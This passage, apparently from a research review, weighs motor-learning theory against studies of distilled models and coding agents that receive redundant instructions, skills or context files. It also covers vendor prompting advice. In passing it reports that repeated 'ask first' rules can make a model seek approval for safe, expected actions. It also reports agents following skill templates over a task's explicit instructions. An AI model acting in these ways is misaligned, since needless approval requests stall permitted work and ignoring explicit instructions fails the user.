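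However, only the teacher has the instruction during training, and the student practises without it. This makes the student more like the people who learned to putt while calling out random letters than like a coached golfer. On Masters's account, their lack of rules protects them under pressure. A model can lose this protection, because anyone can paste the rules into its prompt. The human equivalent would be to give the letter group the coaching instructions just before the final test. Masters didn't do this, so we don't know from his experiment whether those learners would have putted worse.

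Reinvestment theory also attributes the drop in performance to the performer using the rules to control the movement step by step. The Tsinghua results don't require this explanation, because the trained student had never practised with the instruction in its context, and a model can be expected to perform poorly in a condition it hasn't practised. If monitoring were the cause, instructions that lay out steps should do more harm than general ones. The game instructions lay out steps, and performance dropped a lot for three of the four game students. But the mathematics instructions also lay out steps (identify the problem type, choose a method and check the result), and they hardly changed accuracy.

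Anchoring works, as the team's explanation predicts, but its success doesn't rule out monitoring. In Beilock and Carr's experiments, novices who practised in front of a camera later putted well under pressure, supposedly because they had got used to watching themselves. Anchoring likewise prepares the model for the condition that would otherwise cause trouble, so the monitoring explanation also predicts that it would help. But the missing constraint is a simpler explanation that fits the results without assuming that the model monitors anything.

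### Coding agents and instructions they no longer need

Nobody appears to have replicated the Tsinghua results or repeated the experiment with security reminders on code. The student models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and the team trained each only once, so another training run might produce a different pattern.

The models trained for *SecPI* would be good candidates for a test, but the paper's main results cover only prompts without security text. Adding the generic reminder back to those prompts would show whether it makes the models fail on programs they otherwise get right. The effect might be small, because the models already write about security in nearly every reasoning trace and the reminder would add little.

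There is more evidence about coding agents that receive instructions they may not need. *SWE-Skills-Bench* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 98 skills, which are documents with instructions for a particular kind of job. Four combinations of agent and model attempted ten tasks for each skill, with and without the document. The documents raised the average share of checks passed only from 76.6% to 76.9%. Four skills significantly improved the pass rate and two significantly reduced it, one by 17.0 points.

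With 98 tests at the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about two significant results in each direction, so the two harmful skills are weak evidence of real harm. The harm could still be real, because the agents' records show that they sometimes followed a skill's templates instead of the task's explicit instructions, for example by putting required files in the wrong place. Such a conflict between instructions could happen whether or not the agent already had the skill.

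Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Gain*, identified 18 skills whose content Qwen3.6-27B could already supply unaided and deleted them from a benchmark of 81 tasks. If redundant instructions do harm, deleting them should improve the results. The average score rose by 0.2 points (interval −2.4 to +2.7), whereas deleting every skill lowered it by 19.1 points. The deletions affected only 17 of the tasks, so an average gain of up to about 13 points on those tasks is still possible. The model had also picked up these abilities in its general training rather than by distilling the documents, so this is a looser test of context-induced degradation.

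The harm rate in the same study should be read alongside the gains. When agents retrieved skills automatically, they passed 6% of the tasks both with and without skills, 4% only without them, and 13% only with them. The harm rate, which is the share of tasks passed without skills that agents failed with them, is 4 ÷ (6 + 4), or about 40%. But agents passed about three times as many tasks only with skills as they did only without them.

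Studies of context files, which describe a project and its conventions to an agent, also find little effect on correctness. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) reports that files written by a language model mostly repeat existing documentation and raise costs without significantly improving accuracy. It found no clear relationship between a file's length and the agent's success. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) detected no benefit in three Python projects, although it could not rule out effects smaller than about 10 to 15 points.

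Model developers make stronger claims. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5-Codex Prompting Guide* (2025), the model already has many coding practices built in, and "over prompting can reduce quality". OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* reports that leaner system prompts raised scores by roughly 10–15% in a sample of internal tests of coding agents. But OpenAI's advice on leaner prompts includes removing examples and simplifying tool descriptions as well as cutting repeated instructions, so the gain can't be attributed to removing rules the model had absorbed. Anthropic's experience suggests that such text is often unnecessary rather than harmful. Its *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* reports that the company removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for its newest models, with no measurable loss on coding tests. If the old text had been hurting performance, removing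 it would have raised scores, and the company doesn't mention any gain.

The example in this advice closest to a security reminder is OpenAI's warning that repeating rules such as "ask first" can make GPT-5.6 request approval for safe, expected actions. OpenAI recommends stating each rule once, which suggests that the problem is too much emphasis rather than the rule itself. The advice does not always favour short prompts. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* suggests reconsidering instructions such as "be concise", because GPT-6.2 Astra is already concise by default, but it also supplies several paragraphs of coding instructions for developers to add.
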